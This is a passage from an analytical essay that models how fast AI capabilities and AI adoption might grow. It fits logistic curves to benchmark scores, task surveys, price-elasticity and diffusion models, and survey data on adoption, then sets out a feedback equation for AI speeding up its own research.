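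Other evidence from November supports Naam's view that benchmarks overstate AI's abilities. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on actual work from the research group Epoch AI, and none met Epoch's standard for employees. However, Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually matched or beat skilled people on coding and optimisation tasks, and were also improving on tasks that are hard to score.

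Takeoff speed depends more on how fast real-work horizons grow than on their present level. If OpenAI's internal horizon of 12 minutes doubled every 3.6 months, it would reach 27 hours in about two years. At half that growth rate, it would take more than four years. Naam's evidence for slower growth covers four months at one company, an even shorter record than the seven months that dominated the sigmoid fit.

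## The share of tasks that AI can do

Unlike a time horizon, the share of a fixed set of tasks that AI can complete has an upper limit of 100%, which makes it the closest AI equivalent of the market shares that Fisher and Pry studied. Researchers usually measure this share with a benchmark, a standard test on which they score many AI models. Benchmark scores also tend to follow S-curves, but Fisher and Pry's explanation doesn't apply to them, because a model taking a test has no rival to take share from.

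### From capability to score

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, wanted to compare models that had never taken the same test. They gave each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, and assumed that

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. A large α means the questions are about equally hard, so a small gain in capability takes a model from failing most of them to passing most.

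The researchers estimated all these numbers together from 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They left dates out of the fit, but the capability of the leading models still rose in a roughly straight line, by 0.55 units a year, which is about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Epoch AI publishes a regularly updated version as the Epoch Capabilities Index, on a scale where Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150.

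Now suppose that capability grows at a steady rate v, so that C = C₀ + vt. Substituting this into the formula gives

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−αv(t − t₀)))

where t₀ is the date at which capability reaches the benchmark's difficulty. This is a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%, a growth rate k of αv and a takeover time of 4.4/(αv). With v at 0.55, the takeover time is eight years for a benchmark with a slope of 1 and 2.7 years for one with a slope of 3.

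A flattening score is therefore weak evidence of slowing progress. A score s rises at the rate αv × s(1 − s), so if capability grows steadily, the score rises 64% more slowly at 90% than at 50%. Even if capability growth doubled when the score reached 90%, the score would still rise more slowly than it did at 50%. The logit of the score is easier to interpret because it rises at a constant rate, αv, when capability growth is steady.

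The logistic formula also determines what counts as a unit of capability. It treats a rise from 50% to 73% as equal to a rise from 73% to 88%, and a different S-shaped formula would space these scores differently. Epoch AI describes its scale as linear, so a ten-point gain should be equally impressive anywhere on it, but this is true only if the logistic formula is right. A single score also can't show specialisation. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better on a coding benchmark than their capability scores predicted, and worse on one that involves images.

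Few models have scored well on the newest benchmarks, so the data, like those for young technologies, come from the flat early part of the curve. Ho and colleagues think they have probably overestimated how hard these benchmarks are.

### A takeover time for one benchmark

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 difficult questions from many academic fields. Phan and colleagues introduced it in January 2025 in a paper of the same name, when the best score on the full set was 8%. In November 2026 the leading score was 74.2%, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. The logits of these scores are

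ln(0.08/0.92) = −2.44 and ln(0.742/0.258) = 1.06

The logit rose by 3.50 in 22 months, or 0.159 a month, so

takeover time = 4.39 / 0.159 ≈ 28 months

On this curve the score passed 10% in March 2025 and 50% in the spring of 2026, and it will pass 90% in mid-2027.

A logistic curve with a known ceiling can be drawn exactly through any two points, so this calculation can't test whether the curve is the right shape. The two scores also aren't quite comparable, because Claude Fable 5.2 had tools such as web search and the early models didn't. According to a page of notes on Anthropic's tests, also titled *Humanity's Last Exam*, the earlier Claude Mythos Preview scored 56.8% without tools and 64.7% with them. If tools helped Fable 5.2 by the same amount on the logit scale, it would have scored about 67% without them, and the takeover time would be just over 30 months.

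The ceiling, or highest achievable score, matters more. Ho and colleagues point out that wrong answers in a benchmark's official key lower it. If the ceiling on Humanity's Last Exam were 80%, the takeover time would be 20 months and the takeover would already be complete.

Even a takeover time of 30 months is far shorter than those of fuels or steel furnaces, but the score could rise without anyone building or buying anything.

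### The MIT survey of work tasks

In the MIT study *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) tried to measure AI's success on ordinary work rather than on exam questions, which make up very little of anyone's job. They started with 18,786 tasks from a US Department of Labor database of occupations and used GPT-4 to select those on which a language model might save at least 10% of the time, which were 63% of the total. GPT-5 then wrote short, self-contained examples of each selected task, and 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025 answered them in at most 700 words.

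People with at least six months' experience in the occupation rated the answers from 1 to 9. A 7 meant that a manager would accept the answer as "minimally sufficient" without edits. The July 2026 revision covers 6,648 tasks and about 60,000 ratings, of which 60% were 7 or higher. Half of the tasks would take a person more than 2.75 hours.

The researchers contrast two ways in which AI might take over tasks. In a "crashing wave", models go from nearly always failing to nearly always succeeding on tasks of a certain length, then do the same on longer ones. In a "rising tide", success improves at all lengths together. To tell them apart, the researchers estimated how steeply success falls with task length:

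logit of success = a + β × log₁₀(task length)

Mertens and colleagues at MIT found a slope (β) of −0.27, meaning that the log-odds of success fall by 0.27 when tasks take ten times as long. When they applied the same formula to METR's data on software and research tasks, the slope was −1.08. If a model succeeds at 60% of one-hour tasks, the MIT slope implies 53% for ten-hour tasks and METR's slope implies 34%. Newer models had improved by about the same amount at every task length, so they concluded that AI progress resembled a rising tide.

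They checked several other explanations for the gap. Removing METR's shortest tasks barely changed its slope. Errors in the reported task lengths would flatten the MIT slope, but a typical error would have to be a factor of 5.5 to explain the whole difference. They think a difference in the work is more likely. METR's tasks, such as finding a bug, are relatively deterministic, while many of the survey's tasks are less so and draw on a wider mix of knowledge and skills.

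Because success rates fall only slowly as tasks get longer, a small rise in success corresponds to a huge increase in the length of task that models can complete at a given success rate. That length doubled every 2.7 months, which is faster than METR's trend. If the slope were four times as steep, the same yearly rise in success would give a doubling time of almost 11 months. Mertens and colleagues therefore prefer to track success rates directly. These improved more modestly, with failure rates taking between 2.2 and 2.8 years to halve.

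Those halving times imply a takeover time. If the logit of success rises by δ a year, the failure rate shrinks at the proportional rate δ × p, where p is the success rate. With p at about 63% in the middle of the period and a halving time of 2.5 years, δ is about 0.44. The takeover time is therefore about ten years, more than four times the figure for Humanity's Last Exam.

### Forecasts and objections

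Mertens and colleagues extend the trend to project that by 2030, models will have success rates of 88% to 97% on most of these tasks at the minimal standard, and 85% to 96% at the standard of an average worker. They project near-perfect success at the average standard around 2035. The first version of the paper, from March 2026, projected 80% to 95% by 2029 at the minimal standard. The researchers consider their dates early because they doubt computing power can keep growing as fast as it has.

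AI had a success rate of about 57% on the task of median length in the spring of 2024. Extending the curve backwards puts that rate at 10% in late 2018, before GPT-2 came out. It's hard to believe that any language model of that time could do a tenth of this work to a manager's satisfaction. Either progress was faster before 2024 or the raters were generous, and in both cases the ten-year takeover time is too long.

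The blog post *Rising Tides*, drafted with AI help, argues that the raters were generous. They came from Prolific, a platform that also recruits people to evaluate AI, so many probably guessed what they were grading. They may have been especially lenient about long tasks, which would flatten the slope. The post also questions some of the reported task lengths and argues that a "minimally sufficient" legal brief is of little use if someone has to check all of it.

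The survey's format supports the suspicion about long tasks. It limited answers to 700 words, which is seldom enough for a week's work. Much of that work is also finding information, opening files and talking to people, but the survey supplied the information in the prompt and left out the rest. Mertens and colleagues acknowledge these omissions but note that 84% of answers were under 600 words, so the limit seldom mattered. That is only partly reassuring, because the models were told about the limit and could plan shorter answers. The flat slope may hold for the written part of long tasks but not for the whole tasks.

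The survey's newest models are also more than a year old. In Anthropic's table of results, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 17.9% on the Remote Labor Index, a test of knowledge work, and its successor Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%. That is a rise of 1.17 in the logit, which would take well over two years at the MIT rate. A single test can't overturn the survey, but a score that more than doubles in one release looks more like a sudden jump than a gradual rise.

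### Epoch's test for acceleration

A takeover time calculated from a benchmark is reliable only if capability keeps growing at the same rate. Ho and colleagues found that growth rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year in April 2024. For a benchmark with a slope of 2, this would cut the takeover time from 6.2 years to 3.2. However, their method also detected an acceleration 38% of the time, on average, in artificial data that had none. The measured change, a factor of 1.95, also fell just short of the doubling they had set as their threshold.

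Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) is a more careful test. It uses four measures: the capabilities index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of several mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. The researchers fitted eight curves to each measure, from a straight line to a hyperbola. They fitted each curve to the data up to some date, scored its predictions for the next six months, then added one more observation and repeated. This procedure doesn't reward a flexible curve just for fitting past data closely, whereas the comparison of errors behind the sigmoid forecast does.

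Three of the four measures showed strong evidence that progress had sped up since 2023. Two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, gave the best predictions for these three. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. Several curves that bend steadily upwards did nearly as well, so the data can't distinguish a single change of pace from continuing acceleration. The difference matters a great deal for takeoff, because growth is steady again after a single change, while continuing acceleration makes each new benchmark's takeover time shorter than the last.

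WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted its results best. It allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, and companies have not been training their models for those conditions. But it also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so an acceleration would be hard to detect.

The three positive results overlap, since the difficult FrontierMath problems count towards both the capabilities index and the mathematics index. All three measures lean towards mathematics and programming, where computers can check a model's answers and companies can train it by rewarding the correct ones. Epoch AI warns that AI progress may not have sped up as much in other kinds of work. The two-line model also relies on hindsight, because a forecaster in early 2024 would not have known to fit a separate line to reasoning models.

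### How the choice of tasks sets the curve

A new model can improve much more on one test than on another. The table compares Anthropic's scores for Claude Fable 5.1 and 5.2.

| Test | Fable 5.1 | Fable 5.2 | Rise in logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboDojo (simulated robotics) | 27.6% | 64.9% | 1.58 |
| Remote Labor Index (knowledge work) | 17.9% | 41.3% | 1.17 |
| AutomationBench (business workflows) | 31.4% | 51.4% | 0.84 |
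| OSWorld (computer use) | 83.5% | 89.3% | 0.50 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 65.6% | 74.2% | 0.41 |
| AA-Briefcase (knowledge work) | 61.5% | 66.1% | 0.20 |

In Ho and colleagues' model, the rise in logit is the benchmark's slope multiplied by the gain in capability. If the gain were the same everywhere, a takeover on AA-Briefcase would last eight times as long as one on RoboDojo. Some of the difference must come from Anthropic improving particular skills, but either way, the choice of test largely determines the takeover time. The two tests of knowledge work differ almost sixfold.

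Benchmark makers add to the problem because they usually choose tasks that current models fail but future models might manage. Benchmarks therefore tend to leave out tasks that AI mastered long ago and tasks that nobody expects it to do soon. For example, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes a complex board game used to test a weakness of AI models, which in July were still struggling to learn from experience when playing it.

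Davidson measures takeoff from when AI can do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to when it can do 100%. A logistic curve never reaches 100%, but going from 20% to 99% takes 3.1 years at the rate of progress on Humanity's Last Exam and almost 14 years at the rate in the MIT survey. Davidson's median was 2.9 years. Neither set of tasks matches his, because the MIT tasks exclude more than a third of the original list and are weighted equally regardless of economic value, and Humanity's Last Exam consists of exam questions rather than job tasks.

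A success rate is also a different kind of share from the one Davidson uses. Like a time horizon, it doesn't show whether AI succeeds at some tasks all of the time or at every task some of the time. In the second case, an employer who needs 95% reliability can't yet hand any of the tasks over to AI.

The flatter the curve of success against task length, the more tasks become reliable at once, so a rising tide is less gradual than it sounds. In the spring of 2024, estimated success in the MIT survey ranged from 67% for tasks of about six minutes to 44% for tasks of about five days. The difference is 0.95 on the logit scale, or 2.2 years of progress at the survey's rate. If only length mattered, the short tasks would reach 95% in about 2029 and the long ones in about 2031, so nearly all tasks would cross the employer's threshold within two or three years of each other. With METR's steeper slope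 and the same yearly progress, the crossings would be spread over almost nine years. Real tasks differ in many ways besides length, which would spread the dates out further.

### The last few per cent

On a logistic curve, going from 90% to 99% and going from 99% to 99.9% each take a little over half a takeover time. Each step takes roughly 15 months at the rate of Humanity's Last Exam and more than five years at the rate of the MIT survey.

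Small gains in reliability can matter more than the larger gains that came before them. Suppose a job has 20 steps that must all be right, and errors are independent and never corrected. If AI is 95% reliable at each step, it completes the whole job 36% of the time. At 99% reliability it completes the job 82% of the time, and at 99.9% it does so 98% of the time.

High reliability can also remove the need for checking. If a task takes an hour to do and 20 minutes to check, a worker who checks every AI answer and redoes the bad ones spends 26 minutes per task when the AI is right 90% of the time. At 99%, the worker still spends almost 21 minutes, nearly all of it on checking. Once the worker trusts the AI enough to stop checking, that time falls to zero, even though the AI's score has hardly changed. Benchmarks are also least accurate in this part of the curve. If 2% of the official answers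 are wrong, a model that is right 99.9% of the time looks no better than one that is right 99% of the time.

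## From falling prices to the adoption of AI

For AI to take over work in the economy, people have to choose it over what they use now, and a falling price is one reason they might. If a forecaster makes an assumption about how readily buyers switch, they can use an experience curve for AI's price to derive a substitution curve for its share.

### From price to share

Narayanan and Pace (2025), in *Can the Nexus of Scaling Laws Coupled with Constant or Variable Elasticity*, assume a constant elasticity of substitution, σ. When the new product's relative price falls by 1%, the ratio of new units to old ones rises by σ%. If buyers purchase x units of the new product at price p₁ and y units of the old one at price p₂, then

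x/y = A × (p₁/p₂)^(−σ)

where A reflects how much buyers like the new product. Now let the relative price start at B and fall at a steady rate m, so that p₁/p₂ = B e^(−mt). This gives

x/y = A B^(−σ) e^(σmt)

The ratio of new to old grows exponentially, so the new product's share of units follows a logistic curve with the growth rate σm. Multiplying each quantity by its price gives the ratio of spending:

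p₁x / p₂y = A B^(1−σ) e^((σ−1)mt)

The share of spending is therefore also logistic, with the growth rate (σ−1)m and a takeover time of 4.4/((σ−1)m).

If σ is 3 and the price halves every year (m = 0.69), the takeover time is 4.4/1.39, or about 3.2 years. Spending on the new product quadruples each year relative to spending on the old one, so a 10% share becomes 31% after one year, 64% after two and 88% after three. The table shows the takeover time for other values. Its first column of results uses the rate at which solar panels became cheaper, and the last uses the slower end of the estimates for AI test scores.

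| Elasticity σ | Price falls 11% a year | Price halves each year | Price falls fivefold each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 73 | 12.7 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 36 | 6.3 | 2.7 |
| 3 | 18 | 3.2 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 9 | 1.6 | 0.7 |

When σ is 1, the lower price exactly offsets the larger quantity, so the new product's share of spending stays constant. When σ is below 1, its share of spending falls even as its share of units rises. If σ were 0.5 and AI's price halved every year, AI's share of the units of work would rise from 10% to 90% in 12.7 years while its share of spending shrank. AI could then do most of the work while most of the money still went to people for doing the rest.

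When the elasticity is high, the takeover is faster, and a forecaster who watches only market share also gets less warning of it. Suppose buyers like both products equally, but the new one costs 16 times as much and its price halves every year. For any σ above 1, it will reach half of all spending in four years, when the prices are equal. Its share today is 20% if σ is 1.5, 0.4% if σ is 3 and 0.0015% if σ is 5.

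In this model, the share stops moving as soon as the relative price stops falling. In Peterka's, a constant cost advantage is enough to keep the share rising, because the cheaper industry earns more and builds more.

### Which price, and which elasticity?

If σ were 3 for office work, recent falls in the price of achieving a given test score would imply a takeover in about a year. One reason to doubt this is that running the model is only part of a task's cost. If model fees are 10% of the cost and staff time for instructions and checking is the rest, a fivefold fall in fees lowers the total by only 8%.

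Narayanan and Pace use a quality-adjusted price instead. Based on benchmark results for Meta's Llama 3.1 models, they suggest that this price is roughly inversely proportional to the computation used for AI raised to the power of 0.1. If computation grows 4.5-fold a year, the rate Tadepalli uses for the largest models, the price falls by only 14% a year. With σ at 3, the takeover time is then almost 15 years.

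The elasticity is no easier to determine. Narayanan and Pace point out that existing contracts, established relationships and the cost of finding information can keep it low at first, so they also try a version in which it rises as AI improves. In their 27 scenarios, AI takes between 1.55 and 43 years to reach half of a market, with a median of 8.5. Doubling the elasticity halves that time in these scenarios, but doesn't change the date in their constant-elasticity model. The scenarios are illustrations, and their results vary widely because their inputs do.

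### When production lowers the price

Under Wright's law, the new product's share of spending follows an S-curve in the logarithm of cumulative production X. As long as X grows exponentially, the price falls at a steady rate and the curve is logistic in time, as before. With σ at 3, the price must fall ninefold for the share to rise from 10% to 90%. At a learning rate of 20%, this takes about ten doublings of cumulative production.

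Those doublings take longer as the market fills up. If total spending on the two products stays constant, going from 50% to 90% takes nearly four times as long in this example as going from 10% to 50%. A forecaster who measured the first half and assumed a symmetric curve would expect the takeover to finish much too early.

Early growth can also be faster than exponential. At a small market share, production is proportional to X^(σb), where b is the exponent in Wright's law, so each doubling of X comes sooner than the last if σ × b is above 1. That would hold for AI with σ at 3 and b near 1. But this acceleration requires sales to lower the price, and much of the fall in AI prices comes from research.

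Jennifer Robinson built a fuller version at IIASA, the institute where Marchetti and Peterka worked. *Technological Learning, Technological Substitution, and Technological Change* (Robinson, 1980) simulates a market in which two industries compete. Higher output lowers costs, which raises profits and pays for more capacity. A young industry's costs fall faster than an old one's, so its growth tends to roughly follow a logistic curve.

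The result depends on how the new technology's learning curve compares with the old one's. If the new product starts at ten times the old one's cost, its maker loses heavily unless some buyers will pay more. Plastics, for example, replaced whalebone and tortoiseshell before they replaced glass and metal. In her simulations, learning how to make a product more useful or attractive usually had a larger effect than learning how to make it cheaply, because it raised demand and kept profits high. She notes that a factory may prefer a $50,000 machine that fits its production line to a $5,000 machine that slows the line down. Similarly, a firm may prefer an AI model that works with its existing software to a cheaper one that doesn't.

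### Innovators and imitators

The marketing researcher Frank Bass published a model in 1969 that leaves out price altogether. People adopt a product either independently, as innovators, or because others already have it, as imitators. If F is the fraction of eventual adopters who have adopted so far, then

dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F)

Here p measures innovation and q measures imitation. With p at zero, this is the logistic equation with a growth rate of q. Across past studies, mostly of consumer durables such as household appliances, p averages 0.03 per year and q averages 0.38 per year. With those values, a product reaches half of its eventual adopters after 6.5 years and has a takeover time of 9.5 years. Raising p to 0.1 cuts these times to 3.7 and 7 years.

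For AI, p should be high, because a chatbot needs no new equipment and many people find AI features in software they already use. Imitation includes people learning from colleagues and firms adopting AI for fear of falling behind competitors. The model treats adoption as a single event, which suits a refrigerator better than a chatbot that someone might try once and never use again.

American data on use at work don't fit one Bass curve. About 33% of workers were using generative AI in August 2024, about 20 months after the release of ChatGPT. If every worker would eventually adopt it and imitation played no part, the same p would have brought use to about 56% by spring 2026, but the actual figure was 45%. Adding imitation would make the forecast higher. A lower ceiling would fit the slowdown after the first burst, but adoption sped up again in 2025. The most likely reason is that the product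 changed, since the AI tools of 2026 can do far more than those of 2022.

### How many people use AI?

The figures for workers come from the Real-Time Population Survey, an online survey of Americans aged 18 to 64, weighted to represent the population. The share of employed people who said they use generative AI for their job rose from 31.0% in late 2024 to 45.2% in the second quarter of 2026, according to *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* by Bick, Blandin and Deming.

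The same researchers contribute to Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*, which reports that 60.8% of adults under 65 used generative AI for any purpose in August 2026. It gives both 40.5% and about 44% for use at work, so the lower figure is not good evidence of a decline.

Far fewer people rely on AI for much of their work than use it at all. In August, workers spent 5.3% of all working hours using AI and estimated that it saved them 2.1% of hours. AI at work is close to halfway to a full takeover when counting the people who use it, but its share of working hours has not reached the 10% from which takeover time is measured.

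Many workers also don't use AI even in occupations where others do. The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) reports that more than 80% of occupations have at least a fifth of their workers using AI, but only 40% have at least half. In the working paper behind those figures, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) found that scores for how exposed a task is to AI explain only part of the variation in who uses it. People who do very similar work often differ in whether they use AI, so much of the delay in adoption must come from something other than what AI can do.

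Frequent use may be growing faster than the number of users. In polls by Epoch AI and Ipsos, the share of American adults who used AI at least six days a week rose from 8% in March 2026 to 19% in August, as Edelman reports in *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled*.

### How many firms use AI?

The US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey covers 1.2 million businesses in rotating groups of 200,000, and about 20,000 reply in each two-week round. The survey originally asked whether a business had used AI in the last two weeks to produce goods or services. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that the share answering yes rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% in late 2025.

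In November 2025 the bureau changed the question to cover any business function, and measured adoption jumped. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* puts adoption under the new question at 17.3% in early November 2025 and 24.6% by early October 2026. Since 19 October, following a presidential order, the survey has asked about "Super Intelligence" instead, and this change in wording might disturb the series again.

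Large firms are much more likely to use AI than small ones. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, averaged the latest six survey rounds and found that 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 23.3% of those with one to four. AI use also varies widely by industry. In May, the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reported rates of about 40% in the information sector and 14% in retail.

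Company size explains much of the disagreement between surveys of AI adoption. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares three surveys from late 2025. About 18% of firms used AI, 41% of workers used generative AI for their job, and 78% of the labour force worked at firms that used AI. Firms with at least 250 employees are only 0.9% of all firms but have 56% of the employees. If only these firms adopted AI, the adoption rate would be 0.9% when counting firms and 56% when weighting by employment. The 78% figure also comes from senior executives, who may feel pressure to report that they use AI.

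The next table converts the changes into takeover times, assuming logistic growth and a ceiling of 100%.

| Measure (United States) | Earlier share | Later share | Takeover time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers using generative AI for their job | 33.3% (August 2024) | 45.2% (spring 2026) | 15 years |
| Firms using AI to produce goods or services | 3.7% (September 2023) | 10% (late 2025) | 8 years |
| Firms using AI in any function | 17.3% (November 2025) | 24.6% (October 2026) | 9 years |
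| Adults using AI at least six days a week | 8% (March 2026) | 19% (August 2026) | 2 years |

The two questions to firms give similar estimates. At the recent rate, half of firms would use AI around the start of 2029 and 90% in 2033. The estimate for workers is less stable, because it falls to 11 years if measured from the dip in late 2024. The figure for near-daily use is based on only five months of data and could change greatly with the next poll.

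Firms have become fairly good at predicting their use of AI six months ahead. TechInformed, describing a paper from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, reports that in 2023 businesses expected the share using AI to grow by more than a quarter in six months, but it grew by 14%. In late 2025, just over 20% of businesses expected to be using AI six months later, and about 21% were.

Using AI has so far changed little inside most firms. In the Census survey from November 2025 to February 2026, 95.7% of firms reported no effect on their total employment, and the rest were almost evenly split between increases and decreases. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI*. Although 69% of the firms used AI, nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three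 years. Executives used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and they expected it to raise productivity by only 1.4% over the next three years.

### Electricity, computers and the internet

Electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899 and about half some twenty years later, according to the economic historian Paul David. A logistic curve fitted to these figures gives a takeover time of about 30 years. Factories first used electric motors to turn the shafts that steam engines had turned. The larger gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building to suit the work.

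Computers and the internet spread faster, and AI has spread faster still. According to the Harvard tracker, generative AI reached about 44% of workers in a third of the time personal computers took. This comparison favors AI because an early computer cost thousands of dollars, while most people could try ChatGPT for free on a device they already owned. AI therefore spread quickly partly because computers and the internet were already widespread.

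International evidence also shows that first use comes sooner than it used to. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn studied 15 technologies in 166 countries and found that countries adopted them an average of 45 years after their invention, with shorter lags for newer technologies. Comin and Martí Mestieri later found that poor countries' lags had moved closer to those of rich countries, but that the gap in how intensively they used the technologies had widened. Faster first use therefore does not imply that widespread use will follow equally fast. AI seems to show the same pattern within a single country, where many people try it but few use it for much of their work.

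### Can slow adoption limit takeoff?

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan (not the Narayanan of the price model) and Sayash Kapoor argue that it can. Like Sarma and colleagues, they separate the development of AI from its adoption, and they expect adoption to move only as fast as people, organisations and laws change. In areas where mistakes are dangerous, such as medicine, caution slows adoption further. They therefore expect the transformation to take decades, even if AI methods improve quickly.

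They also warned against treating the number of users as a measure of impact. About 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but they put its use at only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The latest figure of 5.3% is above that range, so the share of working hours has grown, though it remains small.

Some of the best evidence for this argument comes from a study of software development, because programmers took up AI early. Demirer, Musolff and Yang followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. As Eastwood reports in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, coding activity rose by up to 180%, the number of projects by 50% and releases of finished software by 30%. People still had to review, test and release the code. App stores received more new apps, but downloads did not rise to match.

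The 180% figure includes agents that work unsupervised and can't release software themselves. Without them, coding rose by 140%, which is a fairer comparison with releases. Suppose developers complete coding and all other steps in sequence, and AI speeds up only the coding, by a factor of 2.4. For releases to rise by 30%, coding must have taken about 40% of the original time. Even instant coding would then raise releases by only about 65%, until AI or a change in working methods sped up the other steps.

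Such a bottleneck slows the effects of AI but doesn't set a fixed minimum time. Demirer expects AI to take over some of the later steps. New firms can also organise their work around AI from the start, and Yotzov and colleagues found that younger firms used it more. If those firms grow at the expense of older ones, the economy can change faster than the typical firm does.

A more fundamental reply is that AI may transform research before it transforms the wider economy. AI companies can use a new model before they release it. Their staff already know how to work with it, and no customer or regulator has to approve its use in writing code or running experiments. If this lets them build much better models, a takeoff in capability could be well under way while most firms still use AI for a few hours a week. The nine years that firms appear to need would then be weak evidence about Davidson's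 measure, which counts what AI could readily do.

The usual delays are shorter inside these companies, but they still exist. Naam's figures suggest that AI could still reliably do only short tasks in OpenAI's internal work. Researchers may also have to wait for experiments to finish, much as developers wait for code review.

Slow adoption in the rest of the economy could also hold back the laboratories by limiting their income. They need money for chips and data centres, and customers who use AI for 5% of their working hours may not pay enough. Investors can cover the difference for as long as they expect adoption to catch up, so slow adoption would delay a takeoff inside the laboratories mainly if it lasted longer than investors were willing to wait.

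## AI that speeds up AI research

The takeover times, learning rates and doubling times in the earlier cases all come from periods when people did nearly all the research. An AI system that can do AI research adds to the workforce developing its successor, which a faster jet or a cheaper solar panel does not do. Each improvement speeds up the work that leads to the next, so a growth rate that forecasters measured before AI systems began doing this research could soon be badly wrong.

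### The feedback equation

Let E be the total research done so far and S the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much work AI can do on a given set of chips. Set both to 1 at the start. Suppose that efficiency follows an experience curve, as costs do under Wright's law:

S = E^r

The exponent r, the returns to research, is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research doubles once. While people do the research, E grows only as fast as hiring allows. Now suppose that AI does all of it, on a fixed number of chips. Doubling efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so the research done each year is proportional to S:

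dE/dt = cS = cE^r

Here c is the yearly research input at the start. If r is exactly 1, E grows exponentially. Otherwise the solution is

E(t) = [1 − (r − 1)ct]^(−1/(r − 1))

When r is above 1, the bracket shrinks to zero and E becomes infinite after 1/((r − 1)c) years, as does the hyperbola Roodman fitted to world output. When r is below 1, the bracket grows and E rises forever, but its percentage growth rate falls.

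Each doubling of S takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the previous one, but twice as many AI researchers are available to do it, so it takes 2^(1/r)/2 times as long. If r is 2 and the first doubling takes 12 months, the next four take 8.5, 6, 4.2 and 3 months, and the infinite series of doublings finishes within 41 months. If r is 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the last, so the first four take 12, 24, 48 and 96 months.

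| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time for ten doublings | Time to infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 1,023 years | – |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 25 years | – |
| 1 | 1.00 | 10 years | – |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 6.3 years | 9.2 years |
| 2 | 0.71 | 3.3 years | 3.4 years |

A value of r below 1 doesn't rule out a fast takeoff, because r determines whether progress speeds up or slows down but not how fast it starts. The table assumes that the first doubling takes a year, but it might take much less. Suppose that r is 0.8 and that handing research over to AI makes it ten times faster, so that a doubling which used to take a year takes five weeks. The next five doublings, a 32-fold gain in efficiency, would take less than nine months in total, even though each would be slower than the one before.

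### Adding a ceiling

No real system can become infinitely efficient. To add a ceiling L, multiply the growth rate by (1 − S/L), as in the logistic equation. In terms of S, the feedback equation becomes

dS/dt = aS^(2 − 1/r) × (1 − S/L)

where a is a constant. When r is 1, this is the ordinary logistic curve. When r is above 1, the explosion turns into a very steep S-curve.

If r is 2, the first doubling takes one year, and the ceiling is 1,000 times the starting efficiency, then efficiency takes 3.1 years to reach 10% of the ceiling and less than five months more to reach 90%. A logistic curve with the same initial doubling time would take 6.8 years to reach 10% and another 6.3 years to reach 90%.

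With feedback, the ceiling also affects the takeover time. Raising it from 1,000 to 10,000 cuts the takeover time from five months to six weeks, because progress accelerates for longer before the ceiling starts to slow it. The takeover time of a plain logistic curve doesn't depend on the ceiling, so a forecaster can estimate it from early growth alone. With feedback, the forecaster would also have to know the ceiling, which is the hardest parameter to estimate from early data.

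### Estimates of r

Researchers usually estimate r by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research input. Tadepalli did this using the staff of AI companies as the research input. He compares his result with earlier estimates by Davidson and Thomas Houlden for computer vision, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill for both vision and language models, and Ege Erdil and colleagues for computer chess. The last column of the table shows the result of applying the doubling rule to each central estimate.

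| Evidence | Estimate of r | Range | Each doubling compared with the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess (Erdil and colleagues) | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | 15% longer |
| AI prices and training (Tadepalli) | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 4% shorter |
| Vision (Davidson and Houlden) | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | 11% shorter |
| Vision (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 13% shorter |
| Language models (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 28% shorter |

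Most of the central estimates are above 1, but only one of the ranges lies entirely above 1. If the first doubling took one year, ten doublings would take just under three years at one end of Tadepalli's 95% interval and about 3,600 years at the other. His growth rates also come from different periods, with the staff figures mostly starting in late 2022 and his main efficiency estimate covering April 2024 to November 2025.

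The value of r may also change over time. Some of the easiest gains can be made only once, such as removing duplicated text from training data or correcting the balance between a model's size and the amount of data. If the remaining ideas are harder to find than past experience suggests, r will fall, and the acceleration could stop well before any physical limit.

### When AI can do only some of the research

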